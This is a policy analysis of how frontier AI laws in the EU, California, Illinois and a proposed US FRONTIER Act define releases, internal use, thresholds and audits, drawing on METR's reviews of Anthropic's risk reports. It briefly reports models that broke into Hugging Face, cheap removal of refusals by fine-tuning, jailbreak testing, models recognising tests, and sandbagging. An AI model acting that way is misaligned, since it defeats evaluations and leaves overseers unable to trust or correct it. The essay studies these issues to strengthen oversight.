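The EU exception is part of the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote that definition, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 of the AI Act describes the exclusion more narrowly, limiting it to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work. A preview that is 60% testing and 40% ordinary business might therefore qualify for the American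 exception but not the European one.

The European exception is also circular when the dispute is about a preview given to selected companies. It applies until the model is put on the market, so it can't be used to decide whether giving the preview counts as putting the model on the market.

The EU can still learn about a model in development, however, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk, but the Commission says that if the argument fails, the developer's duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. That position is in tension with a definition that excludes models still in development, and a court may eventually have to reconcile the two.

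### Confidential releases

Developers sometimes give a new model to selected partners before anyone else, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026. California and Illinois make no exception for confidentiality, so a developer that supplies a new model to one customer under a strict non-disclosure agreement has to publish a report. The developer may redact trade secrets, but publishing the report would reveal that the model exists.

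The FRONTIER Act is more flexible. The U.S. House of Representatives text lets a developer delay publishing its report if the release is "subject to confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security". The developer must still write the report and send it to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the day of the release, and must publish it once it deploys the model without those obligations.

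This is a sensible compromise, because officials get the information even when the public has to wait. But the bill doesn't define "security" or limit the delay. "Security" plausibly covers giving power companies early access so that they can fix software flaws the model has found. It shouldn't cover an agreement meant only to hide a product from competitors, although a company could claim that this secrecy also serves security. A company that supplied a model only to defence contractors might never have to publish.

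### Internal use

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, and the model can cause harm in that time. One of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

Under the Commission's interpretation, internal use counts as placing a model on the EU market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Screening job applicants in Germany would count, but summarising meeting notes probably wouldn't. Writing code for a chatbot sold in Europe is harder to classify, because the company could have written the code without the model, though perhaps more slowly or with more engineers. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a frontier developer would take a risk by relying on the exemption for internal work.

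The American definitions of "deploy" cover only making a model available to a third party, so internal use never triggers a public release report. For internal use, California and Illinois instead require summaries of "any assessment", but a developer that hasn't assessed its internal use arguably has nothing to summarise. The developer's framework must also describe how it reviews assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could call use by its first 300 internal users a pilot rather than extensive use.

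The FRONTIER Act closes part of this gap by requiring a summary of "an assessment" at least every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule. This wording is harder to read as allowing no assessment. For very large developers, the licensed assessor must cover internal use as well as release. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

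Registration duties have the widest trigger. From January 1, 2027, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule. A company therefore has to register before it releases anything, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts and includes nothing about tests.

### Substantial modification

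Developers update their models constantly, and few updates warrant a new safety report. The California and Illinois laws let the developer decide which ones do. Neither law defines a substantial modification, but both require a large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to issue a new report whenever a version scores at least 20% higher than the previous version on the company's own index of dangerous capabilities. The company releases an update every month, each scoring 10% higher than the one before. No update requires a report, but after a year the score has more than tripled. The company could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, but neither state requires that. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantial modifications,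 but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide which modifications are substantial.

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of model weights, and a new feature. The Under Secretary would have to set criteria within 180 days of enactment. Developers would be the first to apply these criteria, but they could no longer write their own.

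The bill's definition has two weaknesses that the criteria would need to address:

- It concerns how the company deploys the model, so it doesn't clearly cover retraining. A month of extra training could make a model much better at finding software flaws without changing the product's features. The company might have to treat the result as a new model, but the bill doesn't specify when a model is new.
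- A change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and a developer may not know that until it has done one. Criteria based on something easier to observe, such as added training compute or a new tool, would avoid the problem.

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties under EU rules only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was trained with 2×10^26 operations, the company could use up to about 6.7×10^25 without taking on those duties. That is more than six times the EU's threshold for presuming that a new model poses systemic risk.

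The one-third limit is reasonable for catching modifications that make a model far more capable, but it is poorly suited to catching the removal of safeguards, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. A firm could do that to an open model and redistribute it without becoming a provider. The original developer would still have had to consider fine-tuning attacks in its own assessment, but nobody would have to assess the modified version that people download.

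In the United States, the difficulty is deciding who counts as the developer of a modified model. California covers a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, which excludes a start-up that briefly fine-tunes someone else's open model. Illinois covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and counts the original training run toward the total. On a literal reading, the start-up is a frontier developer and must publish a report. The Illinois penalty clause for missing reports applies only to large developers, so the start-up risks little by not publishing. But a well-funded company below the revenue threshold could also train a frontier model, publish nothing and face no fine under that clause.

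### Changes to the model and changes around it

The laws mostly regulate AI models rather than the systems people use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found many definitions of an AI system but far fewer of an AI model. The paper proposes that the model consists only of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that everything else, such as the interface, belongs to the system.

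This distinction is clear, but it can help a developer avoid a report. In the earlier example, a model came with a new tool that let it order laboratory supplies. The tool doesn't change the parameters, so under the proposed definitions it changes the system and not the model. California and Illinois require a report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A developer could argue that the model is unchanged, even though it can now do something far more dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's reference to new features covers the tool better.

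The opposite mistake is to fix the system and assume that the model is safe. Sun and colleagues discuss Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which concerned the personal data used to train the underlying model. The regulator let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may still have been embedded in the model. Similarly, a filter on a chatbot does nothing if someone steals the model's parameters and runs the model without the filter.

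When a developer builds its own model into a product for the EU market, both the model rules and the system rules apply, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If another company builds the product, the original developer stays responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, so a contract clause can determine who has to evaluate the model.

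A law can avoid most of these disputes by requiring developers to assess both the model and any system they offer it through. A change to either could then trigger a new assessment.

### Staying under the thresholds

Smaller companies are also exempt from the heavier duties. The state laws measure size by revenue in the previous calendar year, so a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells almost nothing counts as small.

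The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. It defines a large developer as one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A laboratory with revenue of $20 million a year and total spending of $4 billion would qualify. The Act would require it to have a framework and an annual audit, while California and Illinois would require only basic facts about each model and reports of serious incidents. The Act counts spending whether a company records it at once or spreads it over several years, so it can't avoid the test through its accounting choices.

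A company has to meet both tests to count as a large developer, so a laboratory that sold nothing could spend $30 billion without becoming one. It would still have to publish a release report and report incidents or face fines, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. Congress could close this gap by counting a company as a large developer if it meets either test.

The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, which matters because a laboratory with no sales may belong to a group with plenty. However, its definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a mistake, because it covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, the definition includes a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but excludes one that owns it directly. California and Illinois cover control "directly or indirectly",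 which is surely what the bill's sponsors meant.

The bill also accounts for growth sooner. If a company's revenue jumps from nothing to $3 billion during 2027, the states won't treat it as large until January 2028. Under the bill, the company would repeat the calculation on the first day of each month and have 90 days to comply after qualifying.

Compute thresholds also leave gaps. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one at a fraction of the cost. If a distilled model took only 5×10^25 operations to train and kept most of a frontier model's abilities, it would be above the EU threshold but below the American one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that clause. Maldonado adds that newer reasoning models do much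 of their computing when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

All these laws cover only models with general abilities, so a specialised model, such as one trained solely to design proteins, could fall outside them however dangerous it was. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that President Biden's executive order had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one.

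The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator couldn't respond to such gaps by lowering a threshold. The bill doesn't give a reason, but the sponsors may have wanted only Congress to be able to extend the duties to more companies. There is a real risk of covering too many. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

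The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. If a model trained with 5×10^25 operations could do everything that today's frontier models can, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. The European Commission can amend its own threshold in either direction, while in California only the legislature can change the threshold.

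### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented company, finishes training a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 operations in February 2028. From March 1, its engineers use the model to write code for the company's existing chatbot. On May 1, Larkfield gives 40 partner firms, 12 of them in the EU, six weeks of API access.

The contract calls this an "evaluation preview" and forbids the partners from mentioning the model, so that competitors won't learn about it. The partners use the model to process insurance claims and write software, and they fill in a short survey every Friday. Larkfield plans a public release on June 12.

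The company has an office in Illinois and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its revenue is $1 billion a year, and it has spent $6 billion on AI development in three years. It is therefore a large developer under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, but not a very large one under the bill. The example assumes that Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027. It also treats each law as if it applied alone, although the bill would actually displace much of the Illinois law.

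Larkfield had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the EU threshold. For a planned training run of this size, that was probably before training began.

The preview most likely puts the model on the market on May 1. The Commission lists API access as one way to do this, and its list has no exception for small groups or confidential contracts. The partners' ordinary business use makes it hard to claim that research is the sole purpose. Larkfield should therefore finish its full risk assessment by May 1. Its report to the AI Office is also due then, subject to the Code's short extension.

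The main uncertainty is whether the duty started even earlier. If writing the chatbot's code is essential to providing the chatbot, Larkfield put the model on the market in March. A court could also reject the Commission's interpretation and accept that the preview was still part of development, in which case the duty would have started on June 12.

Under Illinois law, Larkfield needed a disclosure statement before it trained or used the model, if it did any of that work in the state. Its framework has applied since January 1, 2028, so any promise in it to test a model before extensive internal use has applied since March. Larkfield must also send the state a summary of any assessment it made of the risks of that use.

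The public release report is due by May 1 if the preview is a deployment. Larkfield can argue that the surveys and the six-week limit show it mainly wanted to evaluate the model. But the partners chose their own tasks and used the results in their business, and a weekly survey is weak evidence of testing. The state has the better argument, though "primary purpose" is vague enough for Larkfield to contest it. The confidentiality clause makes no difference. The annual auditor should also examine the decision.

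The FRONTIER Act's registration, framework and audit duties start on March 1, 2028, one year after enactment. Larkfield must also send regular summaries about internal use. It doesn't need a licensed assessor because it isn't a very large developer.

The release report is again due by May 1 unless the preview was mainly for evaluation. Larkfield can't delay publication for confidentiality, because Larkfield's purpose is to hide the model from competitors. If the partners were power companies that needed time to fix security flaws, Larkfield could send the report to the Under Secretary on May 1 and publish it on June 12. But that option exists only for deployments, so using it would undermine Larkfield's claim that the preview was an evaluation.

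The label therefore has little effect on the likely answer in each jurisdiction, but Larkfield is the first to decide whether the preview counts as a test. If it decides that it does and nobody objects, 40 companies will use the model for six weeks before Larkfield has to publish the safety results.

### A specimen clause

The following illustrative clause is not quoted from any law or bill. It covers a duty to disclose results, because a duty to carry out tests would also need a quality standard.

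> **Risk evaluations (illustrative text).** (1) A "risk evaluation" is any activity that someone carries out to learn, or that is reasonably likely to reveal, whether a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophic risk or whether a safeguard against that risk works. It may examine the model, a system containing the model, or the developer's own use of either. (2) The activity's name, the team that performs it and the document that calls for it do not affect whether it is a risk evaluation. (3) An automated test that a developer repeats in ordinary development is a risk evaluation only if its result materially changes the developer's estimate of the risk. (4) A large frontier developer must summarise in its release report every risk evaluation whose results it has.

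A few more details in the example help show how the clause works. During the preview, Larkfield's product hardening group tries 200 jailbreaks. A partner bank's security team spends a weekend testing whether the model can take over a copy of the bank's network, finds that it can, and emails Larkfield the result. Larkfield also runs an automated coding test every night.

The jailbreaks count as a risk evaluation whatever the group calls itself. So does the bank's weekend of testing, even though Larkfield didn't ask for it or include it in its framework. The nightly test is exempt unless a sudden jump in results suggests that the model has become much better at cyberattacks. The Friday surveys don't count if they cover only whether the model is fast and pleasant to use.

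The clause still doesn't settle when Larkfield has to report any of this. The release report depends on deployment, so the company can argue as before that the preview was a test and wait until June 12. The clause might even strengthen that argument, because it officially counts the bank's weekend as an evaluation. A legislature could fix this by replacing "primary purpose" with a rule that access counts as testing only if recipients aren't allowed to use the output for anything except studying the model. The preview would not qualify from its first day. The drawback is that some useful trials, in which companies learn about a model by doing real work with it, would need a report beforehand. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by letting developers send the regulator a confidential version of the report first.

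A reporting deadline tied to release also leaves out models used only inside the company. If Larkfield never released the model, it would never owe a release report and could keep the results of the 200 jailbreaks private. The law would need a separate deadline for internal use, perhaps when a model first gets access to the company's code or other sensitive systems.

The clause also covers only frontier models, so Larkfield could release a distilled version below the compute threshold and report nothing about it. The company also decides first whether a result "materially changes" its estimate of the risk, so it can dismiss an alarming score as noise. An auditor or regulator with access to the logs could check that decision. But if Larkfield's contract had required partners to withhold their security results from it, nobody could check the bank's findings, because the clause covers only results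 the developer has.

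## When is an assessment good enough to satisfy the law?

The specimen clause would require Larkfield to report its 200 jailbreak attempts, but it wouldn't ensure that they were a good test. An engineer could have copied all 200 from an old public list of jailbreaks that the model had already learned to refuse. Audits vary in quality too, and whether one is good enough depends partly on what the law required the auditor to decide.

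### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An assessor might have to decide whether the developer followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, or whether the model is safe enough. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to give each model a 300-question virology exam before release, and not to release any model that scores above 80%. It releases a new model that scored 74%. An auditor who checks the logs can report that Larkfield kept its promise. A biologist could read the same logs and call the framework inadequate, because exam scores are a poor guide to whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory. To judge whether the model is safe enough, someone would need better evidence, such as an uplift study, and would have to decide how much risk the public should bear.

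A developer can also break its framework without adding much danger. If Larkfield forgot to run the exam before releasing a slightly weaker version of a model it had already tested, it would be breaking its framework, but the risk would hardly change.

Compliance, adequacy and safety each require different evidence. An auditor can judge compliance mostly from records, but judging adequacy requires a standard from outside the company, and judging safety requires a forecast of what people and models will do. The Illinois audit covers only compliance, while the FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would have to judge adequacy and, in effect, safety. A company whose auditor finds that it "substantially complied" can truthfully advertise that it passed an independent audit under an AI safety law, and many readers, including some customers and journalists, will conclude that its models are safe.

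Outside assessors have little practice even in checking whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence of such checks. Developers mostly commissioned tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, and obtained general security certificates.

Gomez and colleagues also compare how quickly findings become outdated. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attackers invent new jailbreaks and developers change the model, while findings about who has the authority to stop a release last longest. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases are roughly 110 days apart. If a developer kept to that pace, an annual audit that tested only its newest model would miss about two releases in three. In a June progress report, METR (2026),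 a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, found periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at release.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can answer the same question with very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that measure how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The levels don't measure how safe the company is, so a high-assurance audit could find that its safeguards are terrible.

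| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with some access to model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
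| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

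Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two highest levels infeasible at the time.

These recommendations create a problem for compliance audits, because an auditor at AAL-1 can notice that a company's documents contradict its stated policies but can't tell whether staff do what the documents describe. That is most of what an Illinois auditor has to find out. An auditor at AAL-2 can find it out by re-running a sample of the company's tests, reading its release checklists and interviewing the people who made the decisions. An Illinois audit at AAL-1 would be cheap and feasible, but it would often miss the violations it is meant to find.

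Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford either. But the maximum Illinois penalty for a first missed audit is $1 million, so skipping the audit could cost a company about as much as an AAL-2 audit.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives an example of relying on a company's word. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. The checklist was sensible, because an evaluator with limited access needs to know whether the company has done anything to distort the test. But an evaluator usually can't check such answers without more access, so anyone who relies on METR's results is also relying on OpenAI's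 answers.

One drawback of the levels is that each combines several things that can vary separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate scales. An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model prompts and read its output. White-box access includes the model's internal activations and the ability to fine-tune it. A company could grant white-box access for two days, or black-box access for two months, and neither would fit neatly into one level. Evaluators often lack time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A statute that set separate requirements for access, information and time would be longer than one that required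 "AAL-2", but a company would find it harder to comply by being generous on only one of them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best public test so far of what outside scrutiny can establish. It concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August on misalignment (when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section makes several claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

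METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, although METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

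The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

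An engineer might similarly agree that a bridge is safe because only bicycles use it, but that conclusion would no longer hold once lorries began to cross. Anthropic would have passed if a statute required the reviewer to decide only whether the risk was low. The answer would have been much less favourable if the reviewer had to decide whether the company's methods would have revealed a high risk. This second requirement is more useful for a law that has to work for next year's models.

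METR had reached a similar result in May, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research in question.

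METR had far more access for the August report's section on automated research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The finding of low risk therefore left open whether the company was in compliance.

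The disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The public report described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was not clearly false, but only readers of the private version would have known that the company was close to its threshold.

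### Who decides what evaluators may publish

The public can't check most of METR's November findings. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its co-founders described as proprietary and useful to competitors. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them.

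Other evaluators have worked on worse terms. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in the summer of 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

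Anthropic has since created three tiers of evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far, and six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and access close to that of staff. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can publicly dispute a removal.

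These are good terms, but Anthropic chose them and can change them. Mother Jones notes that critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so, unlike a paid auditor, it has no fees to lose by being strict. But it relies on the companies it studies for access and free use of their models. A statutory right of access would reduce this dependence more than another rule about fees would.

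In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that the whole discussion of auditing is premature. She says that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge both the company and the evaluator. Companies would then find it harder to get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

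Her argument is strong for safety and adequacy, as METR's reviews confirm, but weaker for compliance. An early compliance audit would provide some of the evidence she wants by showing which promises are too vague to check.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

In American accounting, this phrase from the Illinois law normally refers to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover testing AI models. The closest substitutes are general rules for checking other kinds of claims.

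| Standard | Issued by | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation standards | AICPA | Planning, evidence and reporting for claims on almost any subject | What to measure the claim against |
| ISAE 3000 | International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board | The same, for use internationally | The same |
| Global Internal Audit Standards | Institute of Internal Auditors | The work of a company's own audit department | Outside audits and AI methods |
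| ISO/IEC 42001 | International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | How an organisation manages its AI work | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC | Competence of the bodies that certify companies under 42001 | How to test a frontier model |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators | Minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access | Which tests to run and what result is acceptable |

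None of these explains how to decide whether a frontier AI framework is adequate. They are more useful for judging compliance, particularly the first two. Assurance rules distinguish limited assurance, in which the auditor reports that nothing suggested the claim was wrong, from reasonable assurance, in which the auditor does enough work to state that the claim is right. The Illinois law doesn't specify which it requires. An auditor could spend two weeks on an audit, give limited assurance, and argue that the statute allowed it.

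The general standards also require suitable criteria, meaning criteria clear enough for competent auditors to apply consistently. A promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate" probably doesn't qualify. An auditor following the standards would have to refuse to give a conclusion on that promise, or explain why it couldn't be checked. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" could therefore partly replace the clause California dropped, which would have required auditors to list vague promises. But this depends on auditors treating the general standards as binding, and the Illinois text doesn't name them.

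A state could fix both problems without waiting for an AI-specific standard by naming the AICPA's attestation standards, requiring reasonable assurance for compliance, and letting a regulator approve better standards as they appear. AEF-1 could supply conditions for any new testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. That requirement is vague, but it ties the access to the conclusion.

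### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU has already tried mandatory audits in a field without settled methods. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check compliance with the Act's duties, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as harm to elections or children. A separate Commission regulation requires them to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance.

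The rules are stricter than the Illinois ones in several ways. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative, and a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion on some point must explain why. The auditor can't sell the platform consulting on the same matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform has a month to respond to the recommendations and must justify rejecting any. It can remove confidential material from the published report, but the Commission gets the complete version.

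Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and auditors found failures. But the Act requires measures against systemic risk to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and nobody had agreed how to measure that. Auditors often used definitions and benchmarks supplied by the platforms themselves. Some also declined to give a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, even though compliance with those duties was most in doubt.

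Reasonable assurance is therefore only as valuable as the benchmark used. An auditor can be highly confident that a platform met a benchmark the platform wrote itself. Frontier AI laws based on the developer's own framework have the same weakness by design. For the most important duties, a legislature or regulator would have to set at least part of the benchmark.

### Results depend on the set-up

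A model has no single safety score for which a regulator could set a pass mark. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that safety results can change with small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the test arranges the answers. Anthropic also warned that single-question tests miss dangers that develop over a conversation, because a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

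The computing budget also matters, because it limits how many attempts an evaluator can make. Suppose a model can complete a certain network attack in 5% of independent attempts. An evaluator who makes 20 attempts has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no successes, and might then truthfully report that the model never completed the attack. A criminal who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. Better tools could also raise the 5% success rate, for instance by letting the model run code and correct its mistakes.

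A threshold such as "the model can complete a network attack" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tools, the number of attempts and the spending. If a framework leaves these out, the developer can stay below its own threshold by choosing a modest test set-up. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code partly addresses this problem by requiring evaluators to apply as much skill as likely misusers would, but American laws don't address it.

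A statute shouldn't fix the number of attempts, because the right number depends on the danger and on what an attempt costs a criminal. But it can require the evaluator to report the number of attempts, tools, budget and exact model version, and to compare the test with what a realistic attacker could afford to do. A second evaluator could then repeat the test with a larger budget and check whether the conclusion still holds.

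### Models that recognise tests

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing fake data and obstacles that look designed to tempt them, so a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

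OpenAI studied models that often reason about what an evaluator wants, which it calls metagaming, and found that they obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests had therefore overstated the misbehaviour, whereas the obvious fear is that models behave well in tests and badly in use. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use, so the tests were still useful for judging which model was safer.

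This matters for the choice between an absolute standard and a comparative one. A rule that a model must disobey warnings in fewer than 1% of tests would be unreliable, because the rate in use could be higher or lower. A rule that a new model must do no worse than an older one, like the Code's "similarly safe or safer" test, would be more reliable if the errors affected both models equally. They may not if the newer model is better at recognising the test. OpenAI's finding also covers only one kind of behaviour, in models that weren't necessarily hiding anything. A model that deliberately concealed its abilities might produce errors in the opposite direction.

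More access helps, though it doesn't remove the problem. At AAL-2, auditors would look for sandbagging by examining the model's internals, which they can't access through an ordinary API. OpenAI also relies on observations from training and real use, and on AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. A law could require any conclusion about a model's behavior to draw on at least one source other than staged tests. For an unreleased model, that source might be logs of its use inside the company.

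### Minimum terms that a statute can enforce

Delivery to the regulator is the easiest requirement to enforce, because an official can see whether a complete report arrived on time. The assessor should send it directly, so that the developer can't hold it back. Developers need a chance to correct factual errors, but a poorly drafted rule could also let them soften the conclusions. METR released both the original and an updated version of its May review, with an appendix describing the differences. A statute could address the problem by requiring assessors to file both versions of their reports with the regulator.

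A signed conclusion is almost as easy to check. The law can require a named person to state which question the report answers, with what level of assurance, and whether the finding is positive, negative or impossible to reach. A company then couldn't present a compliance audit as proof that its models are safe without contradicting the auditor. A signature also makes a deliberate lie easier to punish, but it does less to prevent carelessness, since lawyers can supply a cautious paragraph that fits any audit.

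Assessors should also have to state the limits of their work, including every request the developer refused and every redaction that affected a conclusion. METR already does much of this voluntarily. The law would have to override contracts like the one that kept evaluators from disclosing OpenAI's redactions. An assessor could still omit a limit that nobody else knew about, but the developer's record of requests would let a regulator catch some omissions.

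Access is harder to put into law. The Code requires "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues criticise as unclear. A statute can list a minimum, such as test logs, staff interviews, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and a set number of working days, and let a regulator update the list. The statute also needs a consequence for refusing access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds something without good reason, and they cite financial auditing standards as support. Those standards are a little milder, because an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, but doesn't assume the worst. For frontier developers, it would probably be enough to bar assessors from drawing favourable conclusions about anything they couldn't examine, since the company would have to publish the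 gap.

The quality of the method is the hardest requirement to enforce. The law can require the assessor to choose a sample of the developer's tests, re-run them and record the conditions, which would expose invented results and some overly favourable ones. Together with the access rules, this would rule out a two-day audit of documents alone. But an experienced team could meet all these requirements and still choose tests that miss the main danger. A regulator could show this only by having another expert with the same access run different tests on the model.
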